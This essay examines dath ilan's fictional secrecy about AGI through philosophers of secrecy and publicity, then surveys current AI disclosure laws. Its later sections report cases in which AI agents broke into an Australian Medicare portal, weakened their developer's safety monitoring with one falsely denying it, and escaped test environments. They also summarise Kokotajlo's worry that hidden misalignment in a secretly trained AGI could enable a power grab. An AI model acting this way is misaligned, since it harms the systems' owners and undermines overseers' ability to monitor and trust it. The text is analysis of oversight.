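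Rawls was concerned with a society's main institutions, so his condition doesn't forbid keeping codes or troop movements secret. Dath ilan's secret is much larger. It affects what a fifth of the smartest people do, which industries can grow, how closely Governance watches everyone and what anybody can learn about history. A citizen could know every rule of Governance and still be wrong about why her society looks the way it does.

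### Plato, Sidgwick and the enlightened few

The oldest famous defence of deceiving citizens is in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates describes an ideal city and proposes a story now called the noble lie. He would tell the citizens that they had all grown inside the earth, their mother, and that a god had mixed gold into the people fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. The story was supposed to make citizens care about each other and accept their places. His companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation would believe it, but thinks their descendants might.

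Dath ilan's concealment also works better on descendants, who can't remember a time before it. But Socrates hopes that even the rulers will come to believe his story, while the Keepers have to remember the truth to act on it. The Keepers also rely more on silence than on myth, although it is certainly a lie for a fifth of the smartest people to pretend to retire.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, defended secrecy on those grounds. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he pointed out that an act's effects can depend on who knows about it. A particular lie might do more good than harm, but if everyone learned that such lies were acceptable, people would lose their dislike of lying and could no longer trust each other. The lie could therefore be right only if it was kept secret. Sidgwick contrasted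 this with celibacy, which a society can openly permit because most people will want to marry anyway.

He then argued that if it would be harmful for most people to believe that secrecy can make an act right, utilitarians should keep that belief fairly secret too. Luban called this "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

Sidgwick's argument relied on the failings of ordinary people, who might misunderstand a complicated rule or stretch its exceptions. He thought that a community of only enlightened utilitarians wouldn't need secrecy about lying. Dath ilan's citizens are much better trained in reasoning than Victorians were, so this argument should be weaker there. The Keepers can argue instead that if a single person building AGI could kill everyone, it isn't enough for most people to be wise. Even if only one person in a million would misuse the knowledge, a population of a billion would include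 a thousand such people.

In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick's view that it can sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and one result of an act may be that other people find out about it and copy it. In a reply, *Publicity in morality*, the philosopher Brad Hooker notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. Their view could permit the Keepers' secret, but only if keeping it had better results than telling people.

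Defending secrecy this way can damage a person's credibility. Singer's principles seem to require rich people to give away most of their money, but he came to recommend a target of roughly 10% of income. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that Singer still believes in the higher figure and recommends the lower one because it puts fewer people off. Caplan may be wrong, but Singer can't easily prove it after defending concealment in print. The Keepers have the same difficulty, since everyone knows they would hide a danger if they thought it best.

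Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He objected to a society in which an elite acts on one set of beliefs and manages everyone else by encouraging them to hold another. Even if such an elite is kind and correct, the people it manages don't know why their society works as it does, and the elite values honesty towards them only when honesty is useful.

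One reply is that colonial governors were wrong to think themselves wiser than the people they ruled, whereas some experts really do know more. This answers the charge of arrogance, but a patient who doubts an expert can ask questions and get a second opinion, which people can't do about a policy hidden from them. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Robert Goodin accepted Williams's label but gave up the secrecy. He argued that utilitarianism suits governments better than individuals because officials make general rules for large numbers of people. Those people need to know the rules to plan their lives, so Goodin's version doesn't support the Keepers' secrecy.

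The Keepers also have a defense that Sidgwick didn't, because they hide facts about machines rather than a moral theory. *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi, 2020) defines a moral theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to embrace it. Dath ilan doesn't need such a theory. Its citizens may share all of the Keepers' values, and one who learned about AGI might immediately agree to keep quiet. This makes the secrecy less condescending than Sidgwick's, but a citizen can't apply her values to a danger she has never heard of, so somebody else still has to decide for her.

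### Thompson's answer: debate the rules

The political theorist Dennis Thompson looked for a compromise in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens are supposed to judge what their government does, but Thompson wrote that sometimes "the act of evaluating defeats the policy" (quoted in Chinen, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, 2009). He compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which people often explain by saying that measuring a particle disturbs it.

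His solution was to let officials hide the details of a policy if the public has been able to debate openly whether they should have secrets of that kind. He called this second-order publicity. Drivers, for example, can't know which cars on a motorway are unmarked police cars, but they can argue about whether the police should use such cars at all, and vote for a party that would ban them.

The debate has to happen even if officials feel sure that the public would approve of the rules, because people may raise objections or suggest limits that the officials hadn't considered. For example, drivers might accept unmarked police cars on motorways but not outside political meetings.

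Thompson admitted that some policies would fail even if the public discussed them only in general terms. Dath ilan's secrecy about thinking machines is one such policy, because a public debate about whether to forbid discussing them would introduce a billion people to the idea. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* quotes Thompson as suggesting that in such cases citizens might consent "if they had the opportunity". This approach relies on a guess about how a debate would have ended instead of a real debate.

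### Deep and shallow secrets

In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow secrets, which outsiders know exist, from deep ones, which they don't. She was mainly interested in private dealings such as contracts. If a seller refuses to show a buyer the survey of a house, the buyer can insist, offer less or walk away. A buyer who doesn't know the survey exists can't do any of these things.

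In *Deep Secrecy*, law professor Pozen (2010) applies the idea to governments. He argues that depth is a matter of degree, because different people in and around a government know different amounts. A secret is deeper if fewer people know it, if those people do similar jobs, if outsiders know less about what they are missing, and if outsiders find out later. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers would barely change the number of people who know, but they might try to stop the plot because their job is to enforce the law.

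The table compares dath ilan's secret with two American ones.

| | Hydrogen bomb design, early 1979 | Atomic bomb project, 1944 | AGI in dath ilan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who knows** | Weapons scientists and cleared officials | Senior officials, leading scientists and a few members of Congress | Keepers, some politicians and the secret project's staff |
| **What the public knows** | The bombs exist and their design is classified | The army has secret weapons projects | Keepers hide dangerous ideas |
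| **What the public can debate** | Whether to have the bombs and how strict the secrecy should be | Whether and how to fight the war | Slow computers, but not the reason for them |

Classified weapon designs are a shallow secret. An American in 1979 couldn't look up how a hydrogen bomb worked, but she could join a campaign to abolish hydrogen bombs or to relax the secrecy laws. *The Progressive* could also fight the government in court, because both sides knew what the dispute was about. An ordinary dath ilani can't form the opinion that AGI research is too dangerous, or that the Keepers exaggerate its danger, because the whole subject is hidden from her.

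By some of Pozen's measures, though, dath ilan's secret isn't especially deep. Perhaps two million people know it, including politicians as well as Keepers and scientists. Pozen would place a programme known to other branches of government but not to the public somewhere in the middle of the scale. That placement fits the secret inside Governance, but for an ordinary citizen outside it, the secret is about as deep as a secret can be.

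A defender of the Keepers could object that citizens do know the Keepers hide dangerous ideas, and AGI is one of them. Pozen discusses the same problem with the atomic bomb. Everybody in wartime America expected the army to develop weapons, but hardly anybody expected nuclear ones, so the depth of the secret depends on how broadly one describes it. He suggests asking whether what people knew gave them meaningful notice of what they didn't. Knowing that there would be military secrets hardly prepared the public for the radiation experiments that the American government carried out on human subjects during the Second World War.

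A dath ilani who knows about the Keepers might expect them to hide the recipe for a poison. She would have little reason to expect that, because of one idea, gifted people were working in a secret laboratory, everybody was being watched and the computer industry was being held back.

Deep secrecy can also mislead people about their own lives. Pozen writes that the public will see chance where there is a hidden plan, or will explain events by the wrong causes. Keltham makes the second mistake when he guesses that the Keepers oppose computer science lessons because the subject damages some people's thinking. Secret-keepers miss out on knowledge too, because outsiders can't suggest solutions to a problem they don't know about. Dath ilan avoids part of this loss by publishing the decision theory behind its AI research, but nobody outside the project can point out mistakes in how it applies the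 theory.

### A mandate given in advance

Pozen accepts that voters can authorise shallow secrets without knowing their content. Americans know, for example, that their government uses undercover agents and hides the agents' names. Voters set the rules, officials act secretly within them, and voters later judge the results. If officials stay within this mandate and somebody reviews what they did, Pozen considers the arrangement a success for democracy.

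He doubts that people can consent to deep secrets, because they can't rationally consent to future actions they know nothing about. He compares such consent to voting to give up the right to vote. After such a vote, the public couldn't notice its mistake and so would have no occasion to correct it.

The Thellim passage in *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* gives a more specific reason to doubt that the Keepers had a mandate. The highest Keeper wanted more surveillance than anyone had considered allowing. Earlier voters who trusted the Keepers with dangerous ideas can't have meant to approve a measure that nobody had considered.

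Voters could give a broader but limited mandate, letting the Keepers restrict any technology without explaining why, as long as the restrictions together cost less than a tenth of everyone's income and lapsed after twenty years unless voters renewed them. The law wouldn't have to mention machines. Citizens would control how much they gave up, although they couldn't judge whether it was worth it. But somebody would have to estimate the cost of slow computers to enforce the limit, and if the estimate were published, people would learn what they were missing. Dath ilan's educated citizens might then guess the reason for the restrictions.

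Another argument for a mandate starts from the "content-independent character" of political authority, which the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska describes in *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*. A driver should obey a speed limit because a legitimate authority set it, even if she thinks it is too low. If her duty doesn't depend on her opinion of the rule, perhaps a government can also have authority to act in ways she can't examine.

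This works fairly well for dath ilan's chipmakers, who can obey a limit on computing without hearing the reason, but less well for the whole policy. Even a legitimate authority has limits, and a driver knows that the people who set speed limits aren't allowed to read her letters. But citizens who don't know that a policy exists can't tell whether it goes beyond what they allowed the Keepers to do.

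### Approval by representatives

Citizens who can't judge a secret themselves might let elected politicians judge it for them. Pozen thinks this can make a secret more democratic even if the public never hears about it, because each group of officials represents the people in a different way. Dath ilan's highest Keeper went to the Nine Legislators and then to all 324 Representatives, which is much better than acting alone.

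But the Representatives heard her conclusion without all the reasons for it, so their approval relied on the experts' apparent worry. A second vote would have been much better evidence of informed approval if it had been held with the reasons explained, once Civilization could stop the information from spreading.

America's approval of the atomic bomb was even less informed. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. In early 1944, officials explained the project to three leaders of the House of Representatives, who helped get the funding approved without the other members learning what it was for, so most of the people's representatives funded the bomb without deciding to build it. Truman didn't receive a full briefing until April 1945, after he became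 president.

Representatives who hear the reasons can still be misled. Chinen discusses the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The government argued, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had links to the terrorists who had attacked the United States. Congress and the public debated these claims at length, but both were false. A legislator in dath ilan would depend on the Keepers even more, because she couldn't ask an independent expert, a journalist or a foreign government about AGI.

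*Secrecy and oversight in the European Union* (Abazi, 2015) explains that overseers must at least know a secret exists before they can demand to see it or take any other action. When several institutions share a secret, an overseer may also need permission from each of them. Dath ilan's Keepers share their secret with part of Governance, so a Legislator who wanted to tell her voters might have to persuade both.

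This doesn't mean that politicians should always meet in public. Chinen points out that people have drafted democratic constitutions in secret. Kogelmann (2021) argues in *Secret Government* that legislators deliberate best behind closed doors, but only if the institution selects its members in a particular way and outsiders can hold them to account. Dath ilan's closed assembly meets part of this standard, since voters rather than Keepers chose the Representatives, but voters could not later reward or punish them for what happened there.

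Representatives can test the case for secrecy on the public's behalf, which is valuable if they hear the whole case and are free to refuse. But they can't take the reasons back to the voters. According to the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, citizens who impose their will on others owe those people reasons they can understand. In dath ilan, the people burdened by the policy never get those reasons.

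### Predicted later approval

The Keepers' bets suggest another substitute for consent. When they bet against teaching more computer science, they predicted that people would later vote that it had been a bad idea. They could defend the whole secret the same way, by predicting that once the danger had passed and everyone knew the truth, most people would be glad the Keepers had hidden it.

People accept this kind of reasoning in ordinary life. A surgeon operates on an unconscious patient because the patient would almost certainly agree, and friends keep a birthday party secret because they expect the guest of honour to enjoy it. Both the patient and the guest soon find out and can complain. The surgeon and the friends have also met many similar people and know how they usually react. But the Keepers would be predicting how people would react to a situation that has never occurred, and people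 might not find out for generations.

Concealment would also change the people who eventually vote. By then, everyone would have grown up with slow computers, constant surveillance and no history, in a culture that trusts Keepers to hide things. They might approve of the secrecy partly because they had been raised to. People who were adults when the secrecy began might have voted differently, and their opinion seems at least as relevant. Williams later proposed the principle that if people accept a justification of power only because that power produced their acceptance, their acceptance doesn't support the justification.

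Dath ilan could reduce this problem in a way no real country can, because it freezes nearly everyone who dies. If revival works, the people the Keepers first hid AGI from could vote too.

A catastrophe would leave no one to vote on the policy afterwards. Suppose hiding AGI gives dath ilan a 60% chance of survival and 95% of survivors would approve, while telling everyone gives it a 90% chance but only 70% of survivors would approve, because the panic and arguments were unpleasant. Secrecy would have the higher forecast approval, 95% against 70%, even though everyone would be four times as likely to die under it.

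Prediction markets wouldn't correct this if they refunded bets on a vote that never took place, and a trader who bet on extinction couldn't collect anyway. Counting the dead as opponents changes the result. With a 60% chance of survival and 95% approval among survivors, secrecy has an expected approval of 57%. Openness has a 90% chance of survival and 70% approval among survivors, which gives 63%. When a decision might kill everyone, the probability of survival matters much more than the survivors' opinions. The same problem could equally favor openness, since nobody would be left to regret that policy if it led to extinction.

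Even a careful forecast would come from the people who hold the secret, because other traders don't know what the voters would be reacting to. The Keepers know the secret but have never seen the public react to it, and they have an interest in believing the public will forgive them. Pozen similarly argues that an official who thinks the public would consent to a deep secret can't have strong evidence for this, because testing the belief would mean telling more people.

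The Keepers could collect some evidence without telling everybody. They could choose a thousand citizens at random, explain everything, let critics inside the project argue the other side, and hold a secret ballot. If 900 of them wanted to continue the secrecy, the figure for the whole population would probably be within about two percentage points of 90%. The thousand would then have to live under some restriction, which is a serious imposition on people who hadn't volunteered. The recruits who already join the project every year could also vote, but they would be less representative, since the project chooses them for their ability and their careers depend on the project.

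Later approval might also mean something weaker than consent. Mokrosinska's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) uses David Owen's distinction between justification and vindication. Officials can give a justification before they act. An act is vindicated if people later find that, all things considered, they have no reason to regret it, even though it was wrong. A dath ilani who learned the truth might be glad to be alive and still think that the Keepers had no right to deceive her. Until then, the Keepers couldn't claim to act with her authority, and they would have to risk her condemnation.

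### If telling people would cause the catastrophe

The best defence of the Keepers is that telling people about AGI would itself cause the catastrophe. If an open debate led somebody to build a misaligned AGI, the debate would kill the people whose consent it was meant to obtain. A government that let them all die wouldn't have respected their right to govern themselves. Gabriel Schoenfeld defended the secrecy of the atomic bomb project similarly, arguing that self-preservation is the most basic business of a democratic government.

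Pozen thinks necessity is the best argument for deep secrets, but that it justifies them only as a lesser evil, not as democratic policy. Mokrosinska worries that such arguments are hard to limit. Some philosophers hold that moral rules bind until the harm of following them passes a threshold, but officials can argue for lowering that threshold whenever an unforeseen threat appears. For instance, British ministers vetoed the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war under a power meant for exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner warned that if ministers kept using the veto this way, every request for Cabinet minutes would count as exceptional.

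Human extinction is about as high a threshold as anyone could set, but officials would have to act on a probability of extinction, and the probability they require could fall over time. A government that accepts deep secrecy to prevent a 50% chance of extinction will hear arguments for accepting it at 5%, and then at 0.5%. These probabilities are hard to check, especially when the evidence for them is secret.

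Defenders of secrecy would therefore have to show both that AGI is dangerous and that hiding it lowers the total risk, including the risk that the secret project makes a fatal mistake. Suppose that openness leaves a 20% chance that an outsider builds a misaligned AGI and a 5% chance that the official project does. If these risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 24%. Suppose that secrecy cuts the outsider's chance to 2% but raises the project's to 15%, because fewer people check its work. The total falls to about 17%. If secrecy instead raises the project's chance to 25%, the total is 26.5%, which is higher than under openness.

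The Keepers would also have to show that a shallow secret wouldn't be enough. They could tell citizens that research on thinking machines is dangerous and that only one laboratory may do it, while hiding the technical details, as governments hide those of hydrogen bombs. This would reveal the idea of AGI but not how to build it. On Earth, where the idea is already famous, hiding it would achieve almost nothing, though some details might still be worth protecting.

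Dath ilan's other precautions weaken the case for hiding the idea of AGI. It makes powerful computers only in a hidden base, and it watches people closely. If these controls work, a citizen who learned about AGI would have nothing to build it with, so the Keepers would need to explain why people still can't be trusted with the idea. They might answer that a few clever people could manage with slow computers, which is a safety concern. They might also answer that voters who knew about AGI could demand the hardware, but that would mean the Keepers are hiding AGI from voters because the voters might disagree with them, which publicity is supposed to prevent.

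Any proof would also have to convince somebody who was free to reject it. Pozen describes the paradox that the best justification for a deep secret is that the people keeping it can't justify it to others. They can't explain it to everyone, but they could give the full argument to people they didn't choose and couldn't punish, and agree to stop if those people said no. They would have to repeat this as the facts changed. The highest Keeper had a good reason not to explain herself to the Representatives before the information could be contained. That reason became much weaker once containment was in place. If her project ever solves alignment, the danger that justified hiding AGI from everyone else will largely have passed.

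## What must AI developers and governments disclose today?

The largest AI developers now have to tell the public something about the risks of their models, and to tell officials more in confidence. The main rules come from California, New York and the European Union, and Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But nobody on Earth has to present the whole case for a secret AI project to people who are free to stop it.

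The rules apply to the models that take the most computing power to train, often called frontier models. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations and place most of the duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
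|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| **Public** | Safety framework, and a report on each released model | The same | Summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where needed to reduce risk |
| **Confidential** | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | The same | Full safety framework, a report on each model, and incident reports |
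| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Whistleblowers** | Special protection for staff who work on serious risks | General state law only | General EU law |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

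### What goes to the public and what goes to officials

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do about the danger and how they use outside evaluators. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

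California can fine a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the company writes the framework, and vague promises are easier to keep than precise ones. It can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. California's fines are also small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million.

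California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of any assessment a developer makes of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Developers send these every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office also receives reports of "critical safety incidents". Journalists can't obtain either through a public records request. State law lets the office share incident reports with the legislature and the governor, but doesn't list the summaries among the material it may share. From January 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with aggregated, anonymized information about incidents.

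New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendment brought the law close to California's, except that New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also gives officials a little more control by requiring the state's agreement to any change in the schedule for internal risk summaries and letting the state share those summaries with other government bodies. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will receive the reports and can write rules requiring more reports. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce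 the law.

The EU relies more on confidential disclosure. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and give the Commission's AI Office documentation when it asks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these requirements, and following it is the simplest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model by the time it goes on sale. They have to publish summaries only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European regulators can therefore see much more than Californian ones, but the code may entitle the public to less.

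Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later, but on 2 August 2026 the Commission still gained the power to inspect general-purpose models and fine their makers.

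### Who can raise the alarm?

Officials who depend on a company's own reports need employees to tell them when the reports are wrong. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them every month and show the reports to its directors every quarter.

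If the company then punishes such an employee and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This protection is strong, but it covers few employees. An engineer who trains models but isn't responsible for safety has to rely on California's older law, which protects people who report violations of the law. SB 53 doesn't protect either the engineer or a colleague on the safety team for telling a journalist, or for warning the public on X as Jacob Coxon did.

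New York's legislators had planned similar protections, but the final act omits both these and third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general labour law still protects workers who tell a supervisor or a public body about a serious danger to public health or safety.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports online. The directive can protect people who go public, for example when officials fail to act on a report in time. But it mainly helps people who work in Europe, and most staff at the leading laboratories work in California.

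### Could Washington cancel the state laws?

SB 53 does not apply where a valid federal law overrides it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested each of the administration's attempts since then to override those laws. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Congress can override a state law, but an executive order alone can't.

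In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In November, New York was still preparing to enforce its own law from January.

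Neither California nor New York sends auditors into a laboratory, so a federal law that pre-empted their rules could reveal more than both if it required good audits. The risk is that Congress removes the state rules first and then weakens the audits, or lets the replacement expire. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a New York proposal that would go further than the state's current rules, with independent audits by state-licensed auditors, closer scrutiny of how companies develop models and possible limits on their computing power.

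### Models that only the company has seen

California and New York require a developer to publish a report on a model when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to someone outside the company. Lending it to an outside evaluator doesn't count. A company could therefore use a very powerful model internally for a year without telling the public that it existed, although the confidential summaries would cover any risk assessments the company had made.

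The EU's rules have a similar gap. They exclude models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model it plans to sell will cross the computing threshold, which can be well before release.

This gap matters more as AI takes over AI research, because a company can benefit from a model without selling it. A company can also learn something dangerous from an unreleased model, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they found December's weaknesses in cryptography during testing.

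Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks companies will probably use this gap to hide AGI. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expects the first company with AGI to keep quiet for longer, while the system develops more capable successors. The company's leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government order to stop. They would also need fewer human researchers, so fewer people could leak the secret.

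Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the system was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the president early, even if its leaders have bad motives. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supported it would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

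Kokotajlo separates alignment failures that a system tries to hide from those it leaves visible. Engineers can fix the visible ones as they appear. If a system is more capable than its makers and has broad access to their computers, one hidden failure could be catastrophic, and he expects a hurried project to produce at least a few. He therefore thinks secrecy will most likely lead to a misaligned system that a small group wrongly believes is safe.

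His second worry, about power, would remain even if alignment succeeded. The same small group could tell the system to help them take over the government. They might start smaller, for example by asking it how to avoid a trial for the risks they had taken earlier.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness was more dangerous than secrecy, because announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out through spying. Secrecy would then mostly keep the American public uninformed. He compares this to the atomic bomb project, which Stalin knew more about than Congress did.

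He proposes several remedies, though he is less sure of them than of the problem. Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a company's systems reached a set score on certain tests, it would publish the results of its best internal models. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it used internally. It would also publish a safety case, a document arguing that its work isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticise it online without asking permission. The company would still keep the models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

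### Would openness help the wrong people?

The best objection in the replies to Kokotajlo's essay is that publishing test results would help rival companies. China may be able to spy on OpenAI, but a smaller American laboratory probably can't do so nearly as well. Published results would show it which lines of research had worked and help it persuade investors to fund a bigger attempt. Google had a similar problem with its sealed proof, because the announcement alone prompted other people to look for the method.

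One answer is that a company's lead makes the world safer only if the company uses it to work on safety, and outsiders can't tell in advance whether it will. People in the industry may also know roughly what their competitors have achieved, whereas the public has no credible source and can dismiss the rumours as hype.

Another reader worried about misuse, because ten thousand researchers is a large group to trust. Some safety work also requires a version of the model without its usual refusals, so a monitor can't easily distinguish a legitimate test from an attack. This reader later accepted that strict limits on use, together with human auditors who read about one transcript in a thousand, could control much of the risk. Those measures seem adequate for studying alignment, but they are less reassuring for a model that can help design a pathogen, because one good answer in an unread transcript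 might be all an attacker needs.

In a third reply, a commenter argued that openness would not spread power, because whoever chooses the system's goals will still have it. The commenter added that if a company tells the president everything, he may take control. Kokotajlo concedes that the same few people would make the decisions under his plan. Outsiders would gain only the chance to argue with them while there was still time to change course.

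Some of his remedies are riskier than others. A safety case contains mostly arguments about risk, which are of little use to competitors, while a list of test scores is closer to a capability insight. A government could require the safety case first, and restrict the scores to officials and outside evaluators if they proved too useful to competitors.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public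 data from another Australian agency, then got into the Medicare portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files there.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of old test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. OpenAI explained that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. The company had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials".

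Agency staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

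OpenAI would probably not have had to report the breach under California's law, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents. The law defines four kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that injures somebody, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. An agent that copied some files and hurt nobody doesn't fit the first three categories, and the published documents contain no evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The New York State Senate used the same four categories, so New York's law wouldn't have covered the breach either, even if it had been in force.

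The EU's code fits better, because it counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. But the victim was in Australia, the model was internal, and the breach may not have been serious enough. The table shows when each deadline would have fallen if the rules had applied, counting from 12 August.

| Rule | Latest date | Who would have heard |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | The state's financial regulator |
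| EU code, 5 days | 17 August | The EU's AI Office |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | California's emergency services office |
| What OpenAI did | 10 September | An Australian inbox for public tips |

Even under the fastest of these rules, the report would have gone to New York. An American official could then have warned Australia, but the state laws don't oblige anyone to tell the victim. A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't shorten the eight weeks OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done. To do that, a law would have to require developers to monitor internal agents as they work.

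SB 53 would have given little protection to an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia in August. She would have struggled to show a danger of catastrophe, and the law doesn't list foreign governments among those she may tell. California's older law might have protected her if she had told an American agency that the break-in was a crime.

The Australian government also kept the breach secret for part of September. In the messages, officials worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready to. A few days' silence can be reasonable while engineers fix a vulnerability that others could exploit. But the documents that let the public judge both delays came out only on 23 November, after a senator had asked for them. The government now plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

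### Other incidents, and Europe's response

The Medicare breach was one of 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by 16 October, according to *Fortune*. Most dated from May or June. On 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported.

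The false denial comes closer to California's fourth category than anything in the Medicare case, because a model misled its developer about disabling a monitor. But OpenAI would have had to report it only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the company makes that judgement first. If it decides that an incident doesn't qualify, the state may never learn about it. New York and California let members of the public report incidents, but outsiders rarely see what a company's internal agents do.

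By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within the month. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that those conditions include a government's website.

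The investigations could also discourage companies from looking for failures and disclosing them. OpenAI and Anthropic drew attention partly by publishing their failures, while a laboratory that never reviewed its old test runs would have had nothing to report. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating promptly reported incidents leniently and punishing concealment, or failure to look for incidents, much more severely.

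### A secret framework for testing models

The American government also keeps its own rules for AI secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order was explicitly not intended to create a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

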